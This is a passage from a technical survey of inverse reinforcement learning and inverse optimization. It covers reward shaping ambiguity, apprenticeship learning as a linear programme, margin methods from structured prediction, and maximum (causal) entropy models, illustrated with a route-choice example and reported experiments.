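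The general formula already includes shaping. The expression v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a)v(s′) is a shaping term with potential Φ = −v, averaged over the next state. A rationalizing reward is therefore any shaping term minus a penalty of any size on the actions the expert avoids. Shaping terms include constants, because a constant potential of −c/(1 − γ) adds c to every reward.

This ambiguity is much larger than the ambiguity of scale, which a normalization constraint usually removes, as Chan and colleagues point out. Shaping can change a reward in as many independent directions as there are states, so in the two-state process it can change the three reward entries in two independent directions. The expert's choice reveals only the sign of r(1,b) + r(2) − 2r(1,a). Normalization helps little, because a reward of 1/3 for every state-action pair is nonnegative and sums to 1 but still makes both actions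 equally good.

The same ambiguity arises on a road network, where adding φ(j) − φ(i) to the cost of every road from i to j changes the cost of all paths between two given endpoints by the same amount. Burton and Toint's planner avoided this by using prior costs to select one solution. Restricting the reward to a few features also helps. In the two-state process, Ng and Russell's requirement that rewards depend only on the state means that p must equal q and that the only possible shaping terms are constants. For the traveller, no change in the weights on delay and toll adds the same amount to the cost of all three routes.

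The surviving ambiguity matters for Russell's argument that rewards transfer to new circumstances better than policies do. In the two-state process, one possible reward pays 1 for every period in state 2, and another pays 1 only for taking action b. Shaping with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 2 turns the first into the second, so they rank all policies identically. But if the effects of the two actions are swapped, so that a moves to state 2 and b stays, the best policy under the first reward is to take a, while under the second it is to take b forever and never leave state 1. The shaping term would still be harmless if the observer recomputed it for the new transitions, but a learned r(s,a) has the old transitions built into it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour start from this uncertainty about transfer in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.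 *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the study of such ambiguities to other models of how the expert plans.

### Unknown transitions and too many policies

A planner can read the feasible set of a routing problem off a map. In a Markov decision process, the feasible set depends on the transition probabilities, and a mistake about them changes which rewards seem to fit. Suppose the observer believes that b always reaches state 2, when in fact it fails half the time and leaves the expert in state 1. The correct condition is then

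2r(1,b) + r(2) ≥ 3r(1,a).

The reward r(1,a) = 1, r(1,b) = 0, r(2) = 2.5 passes the observer's test because 2.5 ≥ 2, but fails the correct test because 2.5 < 3. Under this reward, the expert should have stayed in state 1.

Errors in the observed behaviour can also rule out every informative reward. If the expert takes action a even occasionally, both actions have a positive frequency, so w must be zero for both and the inequality becomes the equation r(1,b) + r(2) = 2r(1,a). Every policy then ties. In general, an expert who tries every action in every state leaves only the pure shaping terms, just as a point inside the traveller's triangle left only θ = (0,0). *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore allows a small duality gap. It also loosens the flow constraints, because frequencies estimated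 from a finite set of trajectories may not satisfy them.

The number of rival policies is another difficulty. When the process can start in any state, every policy that picks one action per state is a corner of the polytope. With 25 states and four actions in each, there are 4²⁵ such policies, about 10¹⁵, which is too many to write an inequality θ·x̂ ≤ θ·x for each rival. The dual form needs only 100 inequalities, one equation and 25 extra variables v(s). Vavasis's formulation of the inverse shortest path problem used the same method, with distances between nodes in place of values.

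If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the observer can also work with a policy's feature totals, such as the traveller's average delay and toll, instead of its full occupancy measure. Besbes and colleagues use this to fit a form of inverse reinforcement learning into their general framework. In each period, the learner faces a new decision process and chooses a vector of visit frequencies, while the feature weights stay the same across periods.

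### A linear programme for apprentices

Syed, Bowling and Schapire used the occupancy polytope to find a good policy without first choosing a reward. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted average of k known basis rewards R₁, …, R_k, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In a driving task, the basis rewards might score speed, collisions and staying on the road. If the apprentice does at least as well as the expert on every basis reward, it does at least as well on any weighted average. Their programme is to

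maximize B

subject to B ≤ Rᵢ·d − Rᵢ·d_E for every i, the flow constraints and d ≥ 0.

The optimal B, written v*, is the apprentice's guaranteed improvement over the expert. It is never negative, because copying the expert achieves zero. The guarantee depends on knowing whether more or less of each basis reward is better. An observer who doesn't know this can add the negative of every Rᵢ to the list, but any gain on Rᵢ is then a loss on −Rᵢ, so the optimal B is zero and the apprentice has to match the expert on every basis reward.

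Although the programme returns a policy, its dual returns a reward. For weights θ, let r_θ = Σ θᵢRᵢ. The smallest improvement over all the basis rewards is also the smallest over all their weighted averages, so the programme computes the maximum over d of the minimum over θ of r_θ·(d − d_E). The expression is linear in d and in θ, and both range over polytopes, so the order can be reversed:

v* = minimum over θ of [maximum over d of r_θ·d − r_θ·d_E].

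The bracket is the expert's suboptimality loss. The apprentice's guaranteed gain therefore equals the smallest suboptimality loss that any allowed reward can give the expert, and it is zero exactly when some allowed reward makes the expert optimal. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) starts from the inverse linear programme, relaxes the requirement that the expert be optimal, and adds a prior cost vector. Without the prior term, the problem reduces to apprenticeship learning.

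In tests on grid worlds, Syed and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach 95% of the expert's value. On a 48 × 48 grid with 2,304 basis rewards, the linear programme took 11 seconds. The fastest variant of the previous method, which alternates between solving the decision process and reweighting the basis rewards, took 1,128 seconds. The expert in these tests was optimal for the true reward.

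The linear programme did less well with imperfect experts. In a driving simulator, Syed and colleagues built three experts, each optimal for one basis reward and mediocre on the other two. They then averaged the value of each policy over 10,000 random choices of the true weights:

| Expert | Expert's value | Linear programme | Reweighting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
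| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both methods beat the expert every time, but the linear programme did so by less. Syed and colleagues attribute this to ties. The fast driver has the highest possible speed score, so no policy can improve on it and B cannot rise above zero. Any policy that matches the driver's speed score and is no worse on the other two is therefore optimal, and the objective does not favour policies with fewer collisions. The same failure appears in the dual. Putting all the weight on speed makes the expert optimal and the loss zero, but the resulting reward does not depend on collisions.

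### Inverse Markov decision processes

Operations researchers reached the same constraints by extending inverse optimization to sequential decisions, under the name "inverse Markov decision process". Erkin, Bailey and colleagues (2010), in *ELICITING PATIENTS' REVEALED PREFERENCES*, studied when patients with liver disease accept a transplant from a living donor. The state is the patient's health, measured by a standard score for liver disease severity. The actions are to wait or have the transplant. The unknown rewards are quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year.

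Unlike Ng and Russell, Erkin and colleagues had a nominal reward, which was expected life days, not adjusted for quality, estimated from clinical data. As Chan and colleagues present it, the inverse problem minimizes the distance from the nominal reward, subject to v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a)v(s′) for every action, with equality for the action the patient chose. The nominal reward replaces Ng and Russell's gaps and L1 penalty as the way to choose among rewards that satisfy the constraints, and it also resolves the ambiguity from shaping.

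Erkin and colleagues applied the method to a patient who had the transplant earlier than would have maximized expected life days. To their surprise, the recovered values after the transplant matched the nominal ones, and only the values before it were lower. They suggested that the patient either had a poor quality of life while waiting or wanted to get the decision over with, but one observed choice isn't enough to tell which.

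The choice of distance may also partly explain the pattern. In the two-state process, let a stand for waiting and b for the transplant, with nominal rewards r(1,a) = 1, r(1,b) = 0 and r(2) = 1. The condition r(1,b) + r(2) ≥ 2r(1,a) fails by 1. The smallest change that satisfies it, measured in L1 distance, lowers the reward for waiting to 0.5 and leaves the other two unchanged, because a patient who waits collects that reward again in every period, so a small cut has a large effect. Least squares would instead lower the reward for waiting by 1/3 and raise each of the others by 1/6. The patient's choice is the same in both cases, so whether the inferred value of life after the transplant exceeds its nominal value depends only on the distance the analyst chooses.

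## 2003 to 2009: margins borrowed from structured prediction

To avoid θ = 0, Ng and Russell maximized the gap between the expert's action and the next best one, within a bound on the reward. Researchers in structured prediction instead fixed the gap and looked for the smallest weights that achieve it. Reward learning researchers adopted this kind of margin between 2004 and 2006.

### The structured perceptron

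Structured prediction problems have too many possible outputs to list. If each word in a ten-word sentence can have any of 40 grammatical tags, there are about 10¹⁶ ways to tag the sentence. A tagging's score is typically a sum of weights for features such as "*saw* is a verb" or "a noun follows a determiner". Because each feature involves only neighbouring tags, dynamic programming can find the highest-scoring tagging without listing the others.

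In *Discriminative Training Methods for Hidden Markov Models*, Collins (2002) showed that training needs little more than this forward solver. His algorithm, the structured perceptron, starts with all weights at zero and tags the training sentences one at a time. When it tags a sentence incorrectly, it adds the feature counts of the correct tagging to the weights and subtracts those of the predicted one. For example, if it tags *saw* as a noun in "the man saw the dog", the weight for *saw* as a verb rises by 1 and the weight for *saw* as a noun falls by 1.

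With costs instead of scores, the signs reverse and the update is θ ← θ + x(θ) − x̂. For the traveller who chooses B = (2,1) over A = (4,0) and C = (0,4), all three routes tie at θ = (0,0). If the solver returns A, the weights become (2,−1). Route C is now cheapest, so the next update gives (0,2). The weights then move through (2,1) and (0,4) to (2,3), where B costs 7, A costs 8 and C costs 12, and the algorithm stops. If the solver had returned B at the start, the algorithm would have stopped at θ = (0,0).

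Collins proved that the number of mistakes is at most R²/δ². Here R is the largest distance between the features of a correct output and those of a rival, and δ is the largest margin by which weights of length 1 can score every correct output above all its rivals. Each mistake moves θ at least δ in the direction of those weights, so after k mistakes the length of θ is at least kδ. But each mistake adds at most R² to the squared length, because the update never has a positive component along the current weights. Therefore k²δ² ≤ kR², which gives k ≤ R²/δ². For the three routes, R² = 13 and δ² = 1/2, so the bound is 26 mistakes, compared with the five above. The number of possible outputs does not appear in the bound.

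On a standard tagging test, the perceptron had an error rate of 2.89%, against 3.28% for a maximum-entropy model, the usual method at the time. Collins got this result by averaging the weights over all training steps. On his development data, the final weights alone had an error rate of 3.68%, against 3.28% for the maximum-entropy model.

### The structured hinge loss

The perceptron stops updating once the correct output scores highest, even if the lead is tiny. *Max-Margin Markov Networks* (Taskar, Guestrin and Koller, 2003) requires a lead that grows with the number of wrong labels in the competing output. In handwriting recognition, the correct word's required lead over a reading with three wrong letters is three times its required lead over a reading with one.

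Let Δ(x, x̂) be the margin required against a rival x, with Δ = 0 for the observed output itself. In cost notation, the training problem is to

minimize ½‖θ‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to θ·x − θ·x̂ᵢ ≥ Δ(x, x̂ᵢ) − ξᵢ for every example i and every possible output x.

The slack ξᵢ allows example i to miss its margin at a price C. At the solution, each slack is just large enough to cover the worst shortfall, so it equals the

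structured hinge loss = max over x of [Δ(x, x̂) + θ·x̂ − θ·x].

Without Δ, this is the suboptimality loss, which operations researchers introduced twelve years later.

Computing the hinge loss requires solving the loss-augmented problem, which minimizes θ·x − Δ(x, x̂) over all x. The solution has a low value of θ·x, differs greatly from x̂, or both. If Δ counts wrong labels, this is the forward problem with 1 subtracted from the objective for each wrong label, so the same solver usually works.

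Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005), in *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*, proved that the hinge loss is never smaller than the error Δ of the model's prediction. The predicted output x(θ) has an objective value no higher than that of the observed output x̂, so θ·x̂ − θ·x(θ) cannot be negative, and the hinge loss is at least Δ(x(θ), x̂). The suboptimality loss can be smaller than this error, since it is zero at θ = 0 whatever the model predicts.

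The remaining difficulty is the number of constraints, one for each possible reading of a word. An eight-letter word has 26⁸ readings, about 200 billion. Taskar and colleagues solved the dual problem, which has one multiplier for each reading. For each word, the multipliers are nonnegative and have a fixed sum, like probabilities, and the dual objective depends only on how much of that sum falls on each letter and each pair of neighbouring letters. An eight-letter word therefore needs fewer than 5,000 unknowns, plus equations that make the pairs agree with the single letters. Occupancy measures similarly replace the long list of policies in a Markov decision process with a smaller set of unknowns.

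In their structural support vector machine, Tsochantaridis and colleagues kept the original constraints but added them only as needed. Their algorithm uses the same loop as inverse optimization with whole-number decisions, except that it finds the most violated constraint by solving the loss-augmented problem and stops once no violation exceeds a tolerance. They proved that the number of constraints added does not depend on the number of possible outputs. In a parsing test with 4,098 training sentences, the algorithm needed between 7,000 and 8,100 constraints.

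The same test shows why the choice of Δ matters. Researchers usually grade parsers by F1, a score for how much the parts of the predicted and correct trees overlap. With Δ = 1 for every wrong tree, the F1 score was 86.2, barely above the 86.0 of an ordinary probabilistic grammar. With Δ = 1 − F1, it rose to 88.4. The share of sentences parsed perfectly did not improve; it was 58.9% with the first Δ and 58.3% with the second.

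In the handwriting test, the margin method of Taskar and colleagues made 45% fewer errors than conditional random fields, which use the same kind of score but fit probabilities to it. Much of that gain came from kernels, which let the margin method use far more features. When both methods used the same simple features, the margin method made 16% fewer errors.

### The three routes with a margin of 1

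If Δ = 1 for both alternatives to B, the structured hinge loss is the largest of 0, 1 + cost(B) − cost(A) and 1 + cost(B) − cost(C).

| θ | Cost of A, B, C | Suboptimality loss | Structured hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2, 1.5, 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 4, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 0.4, 0.5, 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| (1, 3) | 4, 5, 12 | 1 | 2 |

The suboptimality loss is the same in the first three rows. The hinge loss falls as the weights grow from (0,0) to (1,1), because B's lead over its rivals grows with them. When the weights point in the wrong direction, shrinking them, as from (1,3) to (0.1,0.3), still lowers the hinge loss, but never below 1. The observer therefore no longer gains by shrinking θ to zero.

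This protection requires clean data. If equal numbers of travellers took A and B, the lowest possible average hinge loss would be 1, and θ = (0,0) would achieve it.

The hinge loss is zero when 2θ1 − θ2 ≥ 1 and 3θ2 − 2θ1 ≥ 1. The shortest θ that satisfies both is (1,1), so the method selects a ratio of exactly 1. The traveller's choice allows any ratio from 2/3 to 2, so the extra precision comes from the margin. If the required margin against C were 2 instead of 1, the shortest solution would be (1.25, 1.5), with a ratio of 1.2.

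The form of the penalty on θ also affects the solution. If the observer minimizes the hinge loss plus ½λ‖θ‖², the solution is (1,1) for λ up to 0.5. Above that, both weights equal 1/(2λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. With the L1 penalty λ(|θ1| + |θ2|), the solution is zero for any λ above 0.5, as in the two-state example of Ng and Russell's method.

### Matching an expert's feature totals

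Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a margin to learn from demonstrations. They assumed that the reward is θ·φ(s), where φ(s) lists known features of state s, such as the lane a car is in. A policy's feature expectations are its expected discounted feature totals,

f(π) = E[φ(s0) + γφ(s1) + γ²φ(s2) + …],

and its value is θ·f(π). The observer estimates the expert's totals, f_E, by averaging over demonstrated trajectories. The algorithm then works as follows:

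1. Start a list with any policy.
2. Find the weights θ, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest possible margin t.
3. If t is at most a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for the reward θ·φ, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 is a quadratic programme. It fixes the length of θ and maximizes the gap, which gives θ the same direction as fixing the gap and minimizing the length.

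For the traveller, with costs in place of rewards, suppose the list starts with A. The weights that make the traveller's choice, B, cheaper than A by the largest margin point along (2,−1). C has the lowest cost under these weights, so it joins the list. The best weights against both A and C point along (1,1). B now has the lowest cost, so it joins the list too. No weights can make the traveller's choice cost less than itself, so t = 0 and the algorithm stops.

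The run would have been identical if the traveller's true weights had been (1, 1.9), since B is also the best route under those. Abbeel and Ng therefore guarantee the performance of the policy, not the accuracy of the reward. When the algorithm stops, the observer can randomly mix the listed policies so that the feature totals of the mixture f(π̃) are within ε of the expert's. For any true weights θ* of length at most 1,

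|θ*·f(π̃) − θ*·f_E| ≤ ‖θ*‖ ‖f(π̃) − f_E‖ ≤ ε.

The mixture is therefore nearly as good as the expert, even though θ* remains unknown. Alternatively, a person can inspect the list and choose a policy, since at least one has a value no more than ε below the expert's.

The number of demonstrations the theory requires depends on the number of features k, not the number of states. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − p if there are at least 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/p) trajectories. With 64 features and γ = 0.99, reaching 95% confidence and an error of 10% of the highest possible value would take about 100,000 trajectories. This figure is cautious, since a few trajectories were enough to come close to the expert in Abbeel and Ng's grid world, which had the same k and γ.

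They also drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that tried to hit other cars, and the algorithm reproduced each style. The evidence is qualitative, because there was no true reward to measure against and a person picked each policy from the algorithm's list. The recovered reward weights usually made sense but did not always reflect the intended preferences. The "nice" style preferred the middle lane to the left lane, but the weights for the two lanes were almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077.

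### Maximum margin planning

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) applied the full structured prediction method to route planning for outdoor robots. A robot's sensors detect slopes, vegetation and obstacles, and its planner needs a cost for crossing each cell of the map. Engineers used to tune these costs by hand. Ratliff and colleagues learned them from example paths so that the robot would plan well on new maps.

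For each training map i, let dᵢ be the visit frequencies of the demonstrated path and Fᵢ the matrix that turns frequencies into feature totals. The vector lᵢ gives a loss for each state-action pair, for example 1 for entering a cell that the teacher avoided. In its basic form, the quadratic programme is to

minimize ½‖θ‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to θ·Fᵢdᵢ + ξᵢ ≥ max over d of [θ·Fᵢd + lᵢ·d] for every map i.

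Computing the maximum is an ordinary planning problem in which the loss for each state-action pair is added to its reward. Ratliff and colleagues used linear programming duality to replace the maximum with one value v(s) per state and one inequality per state-action pair, as in the inverse linear programme for Markov decision processes.

Even this compact programme can be too large for a standard solver, so they used a subgradient method, which extends gradient descent to functions with kinks. Each step runs a fast planner on every map with the losses added, giving frequencies dᵢ*, and then updates

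θ ← θ − α[λθ + average of Fᵢ(dᵢ* − dᵢ)].

The update raises the reward for features that the teacher visits more than the planner does. θ quickly approaches a region around the best solution if the step size α is a small constant, and converges more slowly to the solution itself if α shrinks like 1/t. An engineer with a prior guess at θ can penalize distance from that guess instead of from zero, so that the guess plays the same role as Ahuja and Orlin's nominal cost.

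In one experiment, Ratliff and colleagues trained a planner on a single path across a satellite image, then tested it on a different part of the image. When trained on a path that followed a road, the planner kept to roads, and when trained on a path that stayed among trees, it kept to the trees.

A second experiment used laser scans from a helicopter and compared maximum margin planning with two other methods. A classifier trained to predict the teacher's next move was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its paths matched the examples poorly because errors add up over many moves. At 85% accuracy, the chance of 20 correct moves in a row is about 4% if errors are independent. Costs learned from regions that a trainer had labelled by hand also gave worse paths, even though the trainer had already seen the cost maps that maximum margin planning produced. Both comparisons come from one data set,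 so they don't show how large the advantage would be elsewhere.

Ratliff and colleagues treated the learned cost only as a way to reproduce the teacher's behaviour, and did not claim to recover what the teacher was optimizing. A follow-up paper, *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006), added a way to learn new features and applied it to legged robots.

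### Parsers trained by inverse reinforcement learning

In *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Neu and Szepesvári (2009) went in the opposite direction and applied inverse reinforcement learning to structured prediction. They described parsing as a Markov decision process in which a state is a partly built tree, an action applies a grammar rule to an unfinished part of the tree, and the reward is the rule's weight. The correct trees, drawn by linguists, served as the expert's trajectories, so any algorithm that learns rewards from trajectories could train a parser.

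Ratliff and colleagues argued that their problem differed from inverse reinforcement learning because it involved many maps. Neu and Szepesvári answered that many separate decision processes can be combined into one large process. They also showed that removing the margin and penalty from maximum margin planning gives the structured perceptron. Making the perceptron's updates multiplicative gives MWAL, another method for learning from demonstrations.

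They compared these algorithms on newspaper sentences of up to 15 words, using a simple grammar with 3,392 weights to learn. The table gives F1 scores without a penalty on the weights, first on the standard test set and then averaged over ten different splits of the data:

| Training method | Standard test | Ten splits |
|---|---|---|
| Rule frequencies (baseline) | 84.5 | 86.1 |
| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, simplified version | 76.8 | not tested |
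| Structured perceptron | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| MWAL | 86.5 | 87.8 |
| Maximum entropy | 87.3 | 88.3 |
| Maximum margin planning | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| Policy matching | 88.0 | 88.3 |

Policy matching, Neu and Szepesvári's own earlier method, adjusts the reward until a smoothed version of the optimal policy takes the expert's actions. It did best on the standard test, but over the ten splits the last three methods did not differ significantly. All three were significantly better than the perceptron and MWAL.

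Abbeel and Ng's algorithm did worse than the baseline, possibly because it matches feature totals, which here are the average counts of each grammar rule. A parser can use every rule about as often as the linguists did but in the wrong sentences. Neu and Szepesvári also left out the random mixing of policies, because a parser should return the same tree each time.

The perceptron and maximum margin planning rows differ only in the margin, since neither run used a penalty. The margin added 0.6 points over the ten splits.

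## 2008 onward: maximum entropy and the choice to model noise

Margin methods look for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores clearly higher than every alternative. If taxi drivers take different routes between the same two places, no such reward exists. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) argued in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this happens often, because people are imperfect and a planner's model usually leaves out some of what they respond to. They therefore dropped the assumption that the expert is optimal and gave every trajectory a nonzero probability that increases with its reward.

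They kept Abbeel and Ng's aim of matching the expert's feature totals, which guarantees performance equal to the expert's whatever the true weights are. But matching alone does not determine which trajectories to expect. Suppose we add a route D, with delay 2 and toll 2, to the routes A = (4,0), B = (2,1) and C = (0,4), and the observed trips average a delay of 2 and a toll of 1.5. Half the trips on B and half on D would produce these averages, but so would half on B, a quarter on A and a quarter on C.

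### From averages to an exponential

To choose among such mixtures, Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Among all distributions that fit the known facts, it selects the one that spreads probability most evenly, as measured by entropy. If trajectory τ has feature totals f(τ) and the expert's average is f_E, the problem is to

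maximize −Σ p(τ) log p(τ)

subject to Σ p(τ)f(τ) = f_E and Σ p(τ) = 1.

Give the first constraint the multipliers θ and the second the multiplier κ. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(τ) is zero:

−log p(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + κ = 0.

Solving for p(τ) gives

p(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(τ)) over all trajectories. The multipliers act as reward weights. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72.

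With costs, the sign of the exponent changes, so p(x) = exp(−θ·x)/Z(θ). In the four-route example, the maximum-entropy distribution puts half of the trips on B and a sixth on each of the others. B is three times as likely as each other route, so its cost must be lower by log 3, about 1.10. The weights θ = (1.10, 1.10) produce this difference.

### Fitting by maximum likelihood

The same weights maximize the likelihood of the demonstrations, which is the probability that the exponential model assigns to them. The average log-likelihood is θ·f_E − log Z(θ), and its gradient is

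f_E − Σ p(τ)f(τ),

the expert's feature totals minus the totals that the model expects. The gradient is zero exactly when the two match. The log-likelihood is concave in θ, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck on a local peak.

With only the three original routes and θ = (1,1), A, B and C cost 4, 3 and 4, and their probabilities are 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212. The expected delay is 2 and the expected toll is 1.42. If the traveller takes B, with delay 2 and toll 1, the update raises the toll weight and does not change the delay weight. The structured perceptron would not change either weight, because B is already the cheapest route. Maximum margin planning would compare B with a single competing route, while the exponential model compares it with an average over all the routes.

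There are too many paths to average over one by one, so Ziebart and colleagues used dynamic programming. A backward pass from the destination adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each state, which gives the probability of each action. A forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each state.

### Conditional random fields and label bias

This procedure resembles the standard algorithm for conditional random fields, which Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira introduced in 2001 for labelling sequences. A conditional random field makes the probability of a labelling, such as all the grammatical tags of a sentence, proportional to the exponential of its score. Ziebart and colleagues describe their model as extending this idea to planning, with paths in place of labellings.

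Earlier probabilistic methods, including Neu and Szepesvári's policy matching, assigned probabilities one action at a time. They made an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value, assuming optimal choices afterwards. This creates a problem that researchers on conditional random fields call label bias. Suppose the traveller reaches a fork between route A and a toll road that later splits into routes B and C. At θ = (1,1), A costs 4 and B, the cheaper toll route, costs 3, so the action-based model gives the toll road a probability of 0.731. At the second fork, it gives B a probability of 0.731 again. Route A therefore has a probability of 0.269 and C has 0.197, although the two routes cost the same.

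The maximum entropy model gives each of the two routes that cost 4 a probability of 0.212, wherever the forks are. At the first fork, it assigns the toll road a "soft" cost of −log(e⁻³ + e⁻⁴) = 2.69, which combines the costs of routes B and C. The traveller then takes the toll road with probability 0.788, the sum of the probabilities of B and C.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Over 12 weeks, the drivers covered more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The researchers divided the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403 trips. The reward's 22 features counted miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and counted turns by type. To save time, they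 fitted the model to a limited set of reasonably good paths.

Each learning method fitted one set of weights for all drivers and then predicted the path of each test trip from its start and destination. As a baseline that learned nothing, the researchers also predicted the fastest route, using the speed of each road:

| Method | Distance shared with the true path | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
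|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-based model, likeliest path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based model, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy beat maximum margin planning by 3.5 points on shared distance and 6.4 points on close matches, and its advantage over every other method was statistically significant. The action-based model achieved about two thirds of these gains despite its label bias. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from modelling noise at all, and less from assigning probabilities to whole paths. The test measures how well each method predicts routes in one city, but it does not show whether the weights match drivers' true costs, which nobody knows.

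Ziebart and colleagues also applied Bayes' theorem to the path probabilities to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip, which a list of costs alone would not have allowed.

### When actions have random results

On a road network, each turn leads to a known place. For processes with random transitions, the 2008 paper multiplied exp(θ·f(τ)) by the transition probabilities along the trajectory. This approximation assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour.

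Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how the 2008 maximum entropy model can fail when outcomes are random. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe path or try a shortcut, which leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state worth −100. Without discounting, the safe trajectory has weight e, the lucky shortcut ½e and the unlucky one almost nothing. The model in effect treats the lucky outcome as one the agent can choose by giving up log 2 units of reward. It therefore predicts that the agent will take the shortcut a third of the time and almost always reach the goal when it does.

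Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by maximizing only the uncertainty in the agent's actions, given what the agent knows when it acts. With discounting, this causal entropy is the expected value of −Σ γᵗ log π(a_t | s_t). The policy that maximizes it while matching the expert's feature totals satisfies

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a)V(s′),

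V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summed over actions,

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

These are the usual equations of dynamic programming with the maximum over actions replaced by a soft maximum. They now average over chance outcomes, which the agent cannot influence. The shortcut has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5, against 1 for the safe path, so the probability of taking the shortcut is about 10⁻²². The gradient is still the expert's feature totals minus the expected totals, and when transitions are deterministic, the model is the same as the 2008 one.

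Ziebart and colleagues trained controllers in a helicopter simulator on five flawed demonstrations of hovering, which they made by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. The controller learned by maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function had an optimal trajectory that matched the features of the demonstrations. The controller learned with causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, though demonstrations made this way suit a method that models noise.

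Researchers still use the 2008 formula. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) derived it rigorously as the distribution closest to the process's transition probabilities among those that match the expert's features. The derivation does not require that a real policy could produce this distribution. They also found that the published algorithms computed expected visits only approximately, and that exact computation recovered rewards better. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the causal version to very large groups of interacting agents.

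### The same model in economics

Economists had used the exponential formula since the early 1970s, when Daniel McFadden developed the logit model of choice. In this model, the traveller picks the route with the lowest cost, but the observer does not see everything that affects the cost. Each route's cost includes a random "shock", such as an errand that makes C convenient today. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the probability of choosing route x is exp(−θ·x)/Z(θ). With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model, which AI developers use to train reward models on comparisons.

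John Rust extended the logit model to sequences of decisions in a 1987 study of when to replace bus engines. His nested fixed point algorithm solves the soft equations for the current θ in an inner loop and updates θ to increase the likelihood in an outer loop. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) proved that Rust's algorithm is equivalent to maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning when the reward is linear in the features.

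Economists had also found ways to avoid the slow inner loop. Hotz and Miller (1993) estimated from the data how often the decision maker takes each action in each state, and valued the future as if those frequencies continued. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) repeated this step with the improved policy. On a 64 × 64 grid, Sanghvi and colleagues measured training times of 10,699 seconds for maximum causal entropy, 341 for Aguirregabiria and Mira's method and 104 for Hotz and Miller's. With plenty of demonstrations, all three recovered similarly good rewards. With few demonstrations and features shared by many states, maximum causal entropy did better because it requires only average feature totals, not a separate estimate for every state.

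The two fields explain the randomness differently. Gleave and Toyer describe the entropy term as a way to treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, whereas the economists' shocks are real advantages and disadvantages that the observer can't see. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that if the shocks are centred on zero and suitably scaled, both models predict the same distribution of behaviour, so they can't be distinguished by observing behaviour, however much data is collected.

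This difference can determine whether acting on the result helps or harms the traveller. Suppose a navigation service always sends the traveller along B at θ = (1,1). If choosing A or C is a mistake, the service lowers the average cost from 3.42 to 3. If the traveller has unseen reasons for those choices, the average cost under free choice is 2.45, including the shocks, and the service raises it to 3.

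### What the scale means

Under exact optimality, doubling θ changes nothing. In the exponential model it changes the probabilities, even though the routes keep their ranking:

| θ | Probability of B | Negative log-likelihood of B | Suboptimality loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.333 | 1.10 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 0.269 | 1.31 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.576 | 0.55 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 0.787 | 0.24 | 0 |
| (5, 5) | 0.987 | 0.01 | 0 |

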